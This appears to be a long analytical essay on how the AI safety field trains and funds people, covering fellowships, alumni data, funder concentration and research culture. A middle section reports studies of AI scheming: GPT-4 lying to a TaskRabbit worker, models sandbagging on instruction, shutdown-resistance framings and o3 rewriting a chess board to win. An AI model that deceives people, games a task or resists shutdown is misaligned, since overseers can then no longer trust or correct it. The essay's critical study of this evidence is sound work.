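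Next she might take a course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches the basics of AI safety online through set readings and group discussions. GovAI runs a smaller, more specialised course on AI policy. In 2025 it ran part-time and online for 12 weeks, and 16 people completed it. GovAI reports that 90% of survey respondents would strongly recommend it, which shows that they liked the course but not that it changed their careers. The 2026 version is free, takes five hours a week and is for people who already work in American policy.

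Courses can add places much more easily than fellowships can. A few years ago, some people who had finished BlueDot's course expected that a few more courses would make them researchers. They found the next step far harder than they had been led to believe, and some lost interest in the field. One intermediate step is SPAR, a remote programme that can be done part-time and pays no stipend. According to the forum comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, SPAR accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

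### Three fellowships

A student who wants to do technical research will probably apply to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. One who prefers policy research might choose GovAI, and one who would rather work in government could try the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives Horizon's terms for 2027, and MATS (2026) describes its selection process in detail.

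| Programme | Length | Pay | Places | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | about 120 | about 2,200 |
| GovAI, 2025 (pay for winter 2027) | 3 months | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | 81 | 18,000 |
| Horizon, 2027 (places for 2026) | 6 or 12 months | salaries of $78,000 to over $190,000 | 35 | — |

MATS also gives each summer fellow housing, meals, travel, a research manager and $12,000 for computing. Its mentors work at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. Transformer reported that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years.

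MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows in three steps. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest, and about 600 advanced to the third step, where they chose mentors and the mentors ranked them. MATS made offers to about 120 people and put another 63 on a waiting list.

MATS scored applicants for experimental research 50% on research skill, 35% on technical skill and 15% on soft skills such as communication. It multiplied the research part by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the chosen topic. A physicist's research score could fall from 90 out of 100 to 54, lowering her overall score by 18 points. This makes it harder for people from other disciplines to get in, though mentors have only a few weeks to teach them.

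Applications were a poor guide to how well fellows would do. In three earlier cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. This is limited evidence against the test, because people with low scores were less likely to get in, and mentors never rated the applicants who were rejected.

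GovAI selects fellows through a written application, a 20-minute automated reasoning test, a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, research fellows spend two weeks exploring the subject before they settle on a project with a supervisor. GovAI received nearly twice as many applications in 2025 as in 2024, or about 220 for each place. MATS received about 18 for each place. These ratios also depend on how many people with little chance apply, so GovAI may not be twelve times as hard to get into.

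Horizon's fellows train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. Horizon then helps them apply to offices that interest them. The host office directs their work while Horizon pays them, an arrangement that some journalists have criticised. A student couldn't go straight from university to Congress this way, because Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks, for six months.

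### What the alumni figures measure

The programmes' headline figures on alumni are self-reported. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time work in policy and government. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though according to another MATS announcement this covers only people who finished before 2025. GovAI says that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but doesn't say how many alumni it had information on.

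GovAI's figure counts a narrower set of outcomes than Horizon's, so the lower number doesn't mean that its fellowship is worse. The 60% excludes alumni who have started a doctorate or gone to work in another part of AI safety, while Horizon's figure includes any full-time job in policy or government, even one unrelated to AI. Horizon had also placed just over 80 people between 2022 and early 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*, so a handful of people could change its percentage noticeably.

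MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Probably fewer than half of those eligible answered, since MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. An unsigned analysis of the survey breaks down the results for 106 of the respondents. According to the analysis, successful alumni and those still close to the programme are overrepresented in the replies.

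About 64% of the 106 had published something since MATS, and a third had a paper at a leading conference. The two most recent cohorts had published much less, as expected so soon after finishing. MATS also says that its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, about one for every three fellows. Some of these papers would surely have appeared without the programme, because mentors often bring their own projects.

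The survey's employment figures are hard to believe. By cohort, between 83% and 100% of respondents were at an AI safety organisation, and between 50% and 100% were at a leading AI company. Across all cohorts, the shares were about 95% and 81%, so at least three quarters of respondents must be in both groups. Perhaps someone counted safety teams at companies such as Anthropic as both, or miscoded the answers. Either way, we can't tell from the figures how many alumni work outside the leading companies.

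Some alumni who join AI companies don't work on safety there. In its 2024 report on earlier alumni, MATS listed three people under capabilities work, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Three is a small number, but people who had left safety research may have been less inclined to answer.

### Seventy placed, twenty added

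Even a perfect survey of alumni would not measure a fellowship's counterfactual effect, because it would not show what the same people would have done without the fellowship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people complete a fellowship and 70 of them enter the field, but 50 of those 70 would have entered anyway. The fellowship added 20 people, so treating its 70% placement rate as its effect would overstate that effect by a factor of 3.5.

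A programme with a lower placement rate can have a larger effect. If a second programme accepted 100 less experienced people and 40 entered the field, but only 10 of those would have done so anyway, it would have added 30 people, compared with 20 for the first programme. Placement rates are particularly likely to overstate the effect of selective programmes, because an applicant who can beat 17 others to a place may well have found a job without the programme.

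The difference also determines how much a programme spends for each person it adds to the field. MATS spends $27,000 on each summer fellow's stipend and computing, before housing and staff. If it added 20 people per 100 fellows, as in the first invented example, each extra person would cost $135,000, or $270,000 if it added only 10. The same calculation for Horizon would need more care, because a fellow paid $130,000 a year is already doing useful work in a government office.

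Counting people who enter the field also misses some of the benefits. A fellow who would have found a safety job anyway may find it a year sooner or do better work in it. But a fellow may take a post that another good applicant would have filled. If employers have a fixed number of posts, the first programme could bring 20 of its own fellows into the field without increasing the total number of people working in it.

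MATS's survey suggests that both kinds of effect matter. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the whole field more capable, whereas a stronger CV mainly helps its owner beat other applicants, though it also helps employers find good people faster.

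### Comparing fellows with people who just missed

The obvious way to test a fellowship programme is to compare its fellows with applicants who nearly got in. These applicants wanted the same career and impressed the same selectors, so if they do almost as well as the fellows, the programme has added little. In 2011 the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health, and found that a fellowship led to about one extra paper over five years.

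The 63 people on MATS's waiting list are a natural comparison group. Suppose, again using invented percentages, that 70% of the 120 people with offers work in the field a year later, but only 50% of those on the waiting list do. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the true effect could plausibly be between 5 and 35 points. Combining three cohorts of the same size would reduce the margin to about 9 points, and MATS now runs three fellowships a year.

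Comparing people on either side of the cut-off for the top 600 would be nearly useless, even though only a fraction of a point separates the last person through from the first person out. Mentors chose almost nobody from the bottom of the 600, so people just above the line were hardly more likely to do MATS than those just below it.

Using the waiting list as a comparison group also has problems. The applicants mentors ranked higher might have done better even without MATS, which would make MATS look more useful than it is. On the other hand, if many people on the waiting list later join MATS or a similar programme, the comparison will understate what such programmes achieve. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before.

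A lottery would solve the first problem. MATS could fill its last 20 places by drawing at random from 40 people whom mentors rank about equally, and then follow all 40. This would be little less fair than the current selection, because the choice between such people is already close to chance if applications predict performance so badly. Collecting enough people would take several rounds.

The forum commenter who defends MATS suggests following the alumni of several programmes over time. That would be worth doing, but a simple comparison would favour whichever programme chose the strongest applicants. The commenter expects SPAR participants to produce less valuable research on average, and admits that there may be many confounding factors.

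MATS's 2026 review is unusually open about the limits of its data. Its 31-part analysis covers selection across five cohorts but doesn't follow the careers of rejected applicants, and its latest career outcomes come from a survey of alumni. GovAI has built its first full database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve recruitment and career support. Adding applicants rejected after an interview would let GovAI test the fellowship's effect by comparing their careers with those of alumni.

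### Too many junior researchers?

Some people in the field think the programmes have been training the wrong mix of people. In an EA Forum post about what other new fields can learn from AI safety, guneyulasturker reports a common view that the supply of talent has become "over-optimized for researchers". There are many routes for people who want to write papers, but fewer for those who could manage researchers, run an organisation or persuade officials.

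The pace of training makes this more pressing. MATS would train 360 people a year if all three of its yearly cohorts were as large as the summer 2026 one. By comparison, technical AI safety had an estimated 600 full-time equivalents in 2025. Fellows who stay in the field will need managers for years after their 12-week fellowship ends.

GovAI agrees that the shortage exists. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers among the roles most in demand. GovAI itself advertised for similar roles in 2026, including research managers, a manager of its training programmes, a head of hiring and a chief of staff in Washington.

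The evidence on supervisors is more mixed. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for only 80 fellows. A shortage of willing mentors therefore did not limit the programme. Some of the applicants may not have been good enough, which is why MATS asks experts to judge the value of different lines of research before choosing mentors. Supervising someone for 12 weeks is also a much smaller commitment than managing a permanent team.

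Mentors affect both what newcomers study and how many there are. Someone who learns research as an apprentice tends to take up the mentor's questions, so a programme whose mentors share an interest will produce fellows who share it. A commenter on MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 programme complained that MATS might be moving towards policy too slowly, and so attracting people who mainly wanted to join the large AI companies.

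In that review, MATS promised to support mentors in AI governance and make interpretability less dominant. By summer 2026, two of its five tracks (policy and strategy, and technical governance) were outside ordinary technical research. In autumn 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organisations or help build the field. MATS also employs research managers, who take over some of a mentor's work. The typical mentor in winter 2023–24 said this help had saved four productive hours and was worth $3,000. Mentors also thought they had become 18% better at mentoring, so the programme may train some supervisors as well, though people are poor judges of their own improvement.

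In summer 2026, GovAI introduced the Applied Track for people who don't want research to be their main job. Its fellows work on practical projects for GovAI or for partners such as the UK AI Security Institute. Past projects include organising a series of events and designing a course for policymakers. GovAI has also created a one-year salaried post, with $150,000 in seed funding, for people who want to start an organisation. It is too early to know how many people from either scheme will stay in the field.

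Horizon already trains policy staff, so the complaint about junior people applies to it more than the complaint about researchers. For 2027 it has added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience, and a separate fellowship places experienced professionals in the executive branch as quickly as possible. This seems a sensible way to get senior staff, because a three-month course can teach a good manager from another field a lot about AI but can't give a new graduate ten years' experience of running a team.

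## Has reliance on one community and a few funders distorted the field?

Many of the people who award grants, mentor fellows and hire them afterwards came to AI safety through effective altruism, and they often know each other socially. Critics say such a close community is too ready to believe in catastrophe, and that its donors have too much influence in Washington and on campuses. Some critics think the danger is science fiction, but others are safety researchers who take it seriously.

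### How the ideas spread

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and her co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, the very long-term future and threats to humanity's survival have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to a notice of a talk by Ahmed from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they studied four places where the community's ideas form and spread: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

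The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about how to do the most good. These persuade her to work on AI risks, so she takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Eventually she notices that the community that led her to this career is also influencing what companies, universities, journalists and officials think about AI.

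The four channels could reinforce each other. A forecast that human-level AI is close makes a career in safety seem urgent, and a prize draws people to questions the community already considers important. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund also helped by paying for many of the organisations that spread these ideas, but the community survived the fund's collapse in 2022.

The study can't show that this community is unusually closed, because by design it doesn't examine others in depth. Economists also get ideas from mentors, seminars and prizes. The study also can't show whether the community's ideas are true. The claim that machines could escape human control may be true even if someone first read it on a forum. That worry is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

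The way people came to agree does affect how much their agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose that 100 equally well-informed researchers each estimate the risk from AI, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r* because they read and talk to the same people. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × *r*)

independent researchers. If *r* is 0.2, that is about five, and polling thousands more of the same kind of people would never raise it above five. Wide agreement among safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. The same is true of sceptics who all trained together.

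### Safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how often safety researchers write papers with people who study the ethics of AI. Its authors, Roytburg and Miller, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled 2,874 of these as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, based on the keywords in each, and labelled the papers' authors in the same way.

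They then linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of the links between the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% joined people on the same side. Judging by the study's other figures, the share would have been about 51% if the same people had paired up at random.

Part of this gap comes from how the study labels authors. A joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers, however friendly researchers in the two fields are. Every link between the two sides therefore involves someone who has written on both, and such people make up 51% of the network. The published percentages fit together exactly if the study assigned each of these people to the side they had written more about. Roytburg and Miller say that more than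 four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on one subject, which is hard to believe when about half the authors in the network have written on both.

A few prolific authors link safety researchers to ethics researchers, but they hold the whole co-author network together, so we can learn little from this about the divide between safety and ethics in particular. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%.

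The clearest sign of a divide is modest. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The study doesn't measure funding, and its definition of safety includes much ordinary reliability research, so it can't show that donors caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller connect the separation to complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Engineers say that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist misuse and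 to treat different groups fairly.

### Publishing on forums

The way the community publishes gives stronger support to the charge of insularity. According to Transformer, many safety researchers post their results first, and sometimes only, on the web forum LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

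People in the field also share funders, employers and friends. METR hired staff from AI companies and from organisations tied to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Such ties save time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for his research team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers but can just message people he knows. The ties also make it awkward to criticise a colleague's work or an idea that a funder favours.

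One result is duplicated work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for interpretability is misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But Hendrycks is prominent in the field, so the community does tolerate some open disagreement about what it funds.

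Peer review in machine learning is slow and often careless, as defenders of the forums usually point out. That justifies posting results quickly, but not relying on readers who mostly share the author's assumptions. Forum posts get detailed comments within days, and Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar sceptical of the movement, noticed that authors revise their posts in response, much as they would after peer review. He objected, however, that the process leaves out experts. Forum readers have also chosen to be there, whereas a conference assigns a paper to reviewers who may reject its premises.

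Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue that examined the culture of AI safety, argue that a few rich industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, safety researchers who left the forums for the big conferences would still face powerful interests, though different ones.

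The field is also less insular than it once was. By 2026 only about 16% of safety papers at the main conferences had a visible tie to the established safety organisations. Safety papers at these conferences go through ordinary peer review, though the quality of that review is open to question. The criticism still applies to topics that a small group dominates.

### Washoe, Nim and the scheming machines

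One of these topics is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they say they want better evidence because they take those dangers seriously.

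Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia, hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funders abandoned the research after Terrace published his results.

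Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in research on scheming. The first is reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

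Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from testers, but it may only show that models follow instructions.

The story researchers choose can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between them, but the same wavering looks like resistance to human control when the conflict is between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the behaviour persists when the story is harmless. They also criticise researchers for writing that models "pretend" or "understand" when simpler descriptions would fit.

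Summerfield and colleagues connect these habits to the community. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and these authors belong to a close group that expects human-level AI soon. Its members may be too quick to see results they fear. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had passed formal peer review.

Peer review might not have helped much. The Gardners published their early results in *Science*, and Terrace's careful counting exposed the problem. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that safety researchers usually release their code and data, which makes such a check easier to repeat on a language model than on a chimpanzee. They also accept some of the results, including that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program.

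This criticism therefore holds for particular studies, and it is the best evidence that insularity has affected the field's results. It doesn't show that models can't scheme. Summerfield and colleagues say the evidence they reviewed was too weak for strong claims either way. They wrote in mid-2025, so their verdict doesn't cover later findings.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had helped create. Three senators working on AI laws with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow who dealt with AI or biosecurity.

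The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay such fellows. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies made the complaint more serious. Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the experts Open Philanthropy funded would promote licences for advanced AI, which only the richest companies could easily obtain.

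Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that such rules would mainly burden the largest developers and so help smaller ones. He denied that money motivated anyone, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing, so on that issue at least the network was not simply promoting the company's wishes. The financial tie to Anthropic is still a conflict of interest, even if no one acts on it.

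Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship didn't pursue any particular policy, select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. The document makes Zwetsloot's claim about selection somewhat less convincing, but it doesn't show that Horizon turned away people who disagreed.

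The senators' offices that replied said that senators or their senior staff made the decisions. Very few people in Congress understood AI, and Zwetsloot argued that without experts of its own, Congress would be at the mercy of corporate lobbyists. Congress's need for experts is a good reason to have fellows, but it does less to justify so many of them depending on one donor.

Similar questions apply to RAND, a think tank that received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the document was unfinished and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. In October 2023, its president told an internal meeting that RAND's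 analyses had informed export controls and a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

These reports show that the network had influence, but not that it led Congress or the White House to adopt a worse policy. Fortune (2023) went too far in calling this influence covert, since Horizon named its fellows and their offices on its own website. The complaint about disclosure is still fair, because few people who met a fellow would have known who was ultimately paying.

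The dispute has since become more hostile. In an April report on influencers who warn about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Sacks has started his own political fund to influence AI policy. Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

### Clubs on campus

An investigation by The Washington Post in July 2023 had already raised similar concerns about students. The Anchorage Daily News reprint, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), says safety clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in America and Europe in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. This money gives student leaders a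 financial reason not to change their minds about AI risk.

Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's club, had planned to recruit many students and guide the most promising towards careers in the field. He wrote that the club would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. It may be sensible for a new club to avoid conflict with faculty, but those professors were the people best able to tell students where an argument was weak.

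Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's work on AI ethics, told the Washington Post that the movement had hijacked the conversation and drawn attention away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Levine replied that those harms also deserve a robust response, but that Open Philanthropy had chosen to focus on risks that others were ignoring because they seemed speculative. In the forum discussion *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee thanked the reporter for letting the organisation respond before publication and said the organisation was very excited by the students' work.

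The charge that donors bought the students' beliefs is weak. Mukobi at first found it hard to believe that AI was dangerous, but became convinced as AI improved. About 100 students joined his club's discussions, and most received nothing close to a leader's salary. Stanford's computer science department was also about to offer its own course on alignment, which would let students study the subject without joining a movement.

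### One main funder

Levine's argument that nobody else would pay is convincing for the early years. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that working on these risks brought little money or status. The argument is much weaker now that governments, companies and other foundations also fund safety research. Yet Coefficient Giving still supplied about three quarters of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, according to one rough estimate.

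Relying on one funder is risky even if that funder is honest and careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a field's only funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good line of research, leaving it with no money. With four such funders judging independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if the four take their advice from the same people, the chance rises back towards 30%. New donors therefore help much less if they copy Coefficient Giving's choices.

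Dependence on a few funders can also discourage people from speaking openly. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on the campaign in Washington, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who complained that officials were taking existential risk for granted with little evidence. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One case can't show how common this fear is, and surveys may miss people who keep quiet for the same reason.

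Some evidence suggests that opinion in the field is not uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)* is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, according to *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*. Some experts wanted the field to be more independent and less connected to the leading AI companies. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field.

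Transformer also relies mainly on Coefficient Giving, yet it published a long essay about the dangers of a field that depends on the same funder and its friends. The essay discloses the connection, and its publication suggests that grantees can criticise the funder's circle without being punished. But because Transformer depends on that funder, its essay can't settle whether the funder has too much power.

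The field's close community sometimes accepted weak evidence, and the sources of its money were not always obvious to the people it advised. But there is little evidence that people came to believe in catastrophe because donors paid them, or that donors captured American policy. Dependence on one main funder is harder to excuse now than in 2016. It probably matters most for work that few universities or companies would support, such as research on whether AI systems scheme, because a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has few other places to apply.

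## Do these institutions produce the right mix of theory and practice?

Funders, mentors and universities influence which dangers of AI people study and how they study them. A researcher who worries about scheming can try to prove something about goal-directed machines in general or run experiments on a chatbot. A policy researcher can study how great powers might share control of AI or write a checklist for inspectors. People describe both as choices between theory and practice, but a proof has little in common with a study of diplomacy, so the question of the right mix needs separate answers for technical work and governance.

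### Proofs and experiments

In technical safety, theory mostly means foundational research, which looks for principles that would hold for any sufficiently capable system, including systems nobody has built. The forum post *PSA* says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, apart from the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and, probably, a new organisation called Sequent. The post acknowledges some doubt about which work counts. If making today's chatbots more honest is a step towards aligning their successors, many more people are working on the problem.

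People who want more foundational work point out that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before it exists, and that a failed experiment on a real one could leave no chance to try again. Until one exists, researchers have to use stand-ins. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why this is risky in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). A developer can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers use honesty tests, small models trained to misbehave and probes of a model's internals. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the system they care about.

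Scientists often judge such things badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Later work corrected that mistake, but if scientists wrongly judged a dangerous AI to be safe, a developer might release it before anyone found the error.

Researchers can also go wrong when they combine good results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a model is scheming. A scheming model passes any one test 10% of the time, and an honest model always passes. If the model passes three tests whose errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if the tests share a weakness, so that a scheming model that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to about 1 in 41.

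This is a strong argument against relying on many experiments, but it gives less support to theory, because the idealised agent in a theorem is also a stand-in for the real system. Somebody still has to judge whether the two are alike.

Nine of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 thought that the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. One of them, Alex Turner, gave an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which advised against using reinforcement learning on a very capable AI because the AI would learn to maximise its reward signal. Turner said that some systems might turn out that way, but that nothing in the method guarantees it. He complained that people had built long chains of reasoning without looking for ways to test them.

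Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another interviewee, said more bluntly that past research programmes that had produced only theory "did not work that well", and he expected the same of the current ones. Nobody from MIRI, the main target of these criticisms, took part in the interviews. Evan Hubinger partly defended MIRI by saying that theory had been the best anyone could do before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but by the time of the interview he thought "the best work to do is all empirical".

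Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement to the US Senate that safety research on the most advanced AI systems is necessary, and called this a major reason for Anthropic's existence. The argument suits Anthropic because it offers a safety reason for building such systems, but it could still be correct, since some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models.

Now that there is so much to experiment on, the best reason for most researchers to do experiments is that the results can show them they are wrong. Foundational work is useful because it covers dangers for which no experiment yet exists, and it is cheap because theorists need no large models. Universities should in principle be good at it, but researchers who hope for tenure may hesitate to spend three years on a proof that might not work. Some funders support it, including the British government through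 its Safeguarded AI programme.

Nobody has measured how much of the field's effort goes into foundational research, so we can't say precisely whether there is too little. But if *PSA* is even roughly right, a handful of groups are working on what many in the field consider the central problem. Doubling the number of groups would take few people away from experiments.

### Written answers or people who can answer

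Governance research can be theoretical without mathematics. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, divides the field into research that clarifies the problem, such as a history of arms control; research that identifies the options; and concrete proposals, such as a draft law. A funder who wants results will naturally prefer concrete proposals.

Allan Dafoe, then running GovAI, argued against judging research this way in a September 2020 essay. He began with the decisions that generals, chief executives or heads of state will one day have to make about AI. He argued that research helps if it gives them something useful when they make those decisions. That could be a technical solution, but also a trusted adviser or a shared understanding of the risk.

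In Dafoe's *product model*, the value of research lies in its written answer. This suits well-defined problems, such as his example of research on a Covid-19 vaccine. In his *field-building model*, most of the value comes from researchers learning the subject, gaining authority and contacts, and training junior colleagues. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from such benefits and the rest from the written product.

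Dafoe used the control of nuclear weapons to argue that an attempt to solve the control of AI many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that people who had tried would be much better prepared. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But no plan written in 1913 could have dealt with the negotiations of 1945 and 1946, which depended on Soviet espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few men. The most serious plan for international control needed the technical skill of people like Robert Oppenheimer. One general nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view the man who then presented it argued for it badly.

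Even the vaccine example partly supports his view, because the scientists who developed Covid vaccines so quickly had worked on the methods for years. Still, the 80% is one person's estimate, and he led an organisation that worked to build the field. The field-building model also makes results hard to judge, because if nobody uses a report, its author can always say that writing it was good training. Dafoe partly addressed this problem by advising researchers to focus on producing good written work anyway, since that is how they gain expertise and a reputation. The model also suited Open Philanthropy, which at the time funded research partly because it could not tell which policies would help.

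### The compute threshold

Rules based on a *compute threshold* offer a partial test of the two models. These rules apply once a developer trains an AI model with more than a set number of operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵.

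Researchers had been interested in computing power for years before that. It was on Dafoe's research agenda in 2018, and RAND's president said RAND's analyses had informed the 2023 executive action.

The form of these rules fits the product model, because an official can copy a threshold into a legal text, but their timing fits the field-building model better. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the executive order followed eleven months later, too soon to train a team of experts from nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2024, too late to influence the order. If its authors influenced the order, they did so through earlier work or advice.

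It is not publicly clear who chose the two numbers. Officials might also have chosen computing power without help from philanthropists, since it is one of the few things about a model that a developer can estimate before training. The case therefore makes Dafoe's view plausible but does not confirm a figure close to his 80%.

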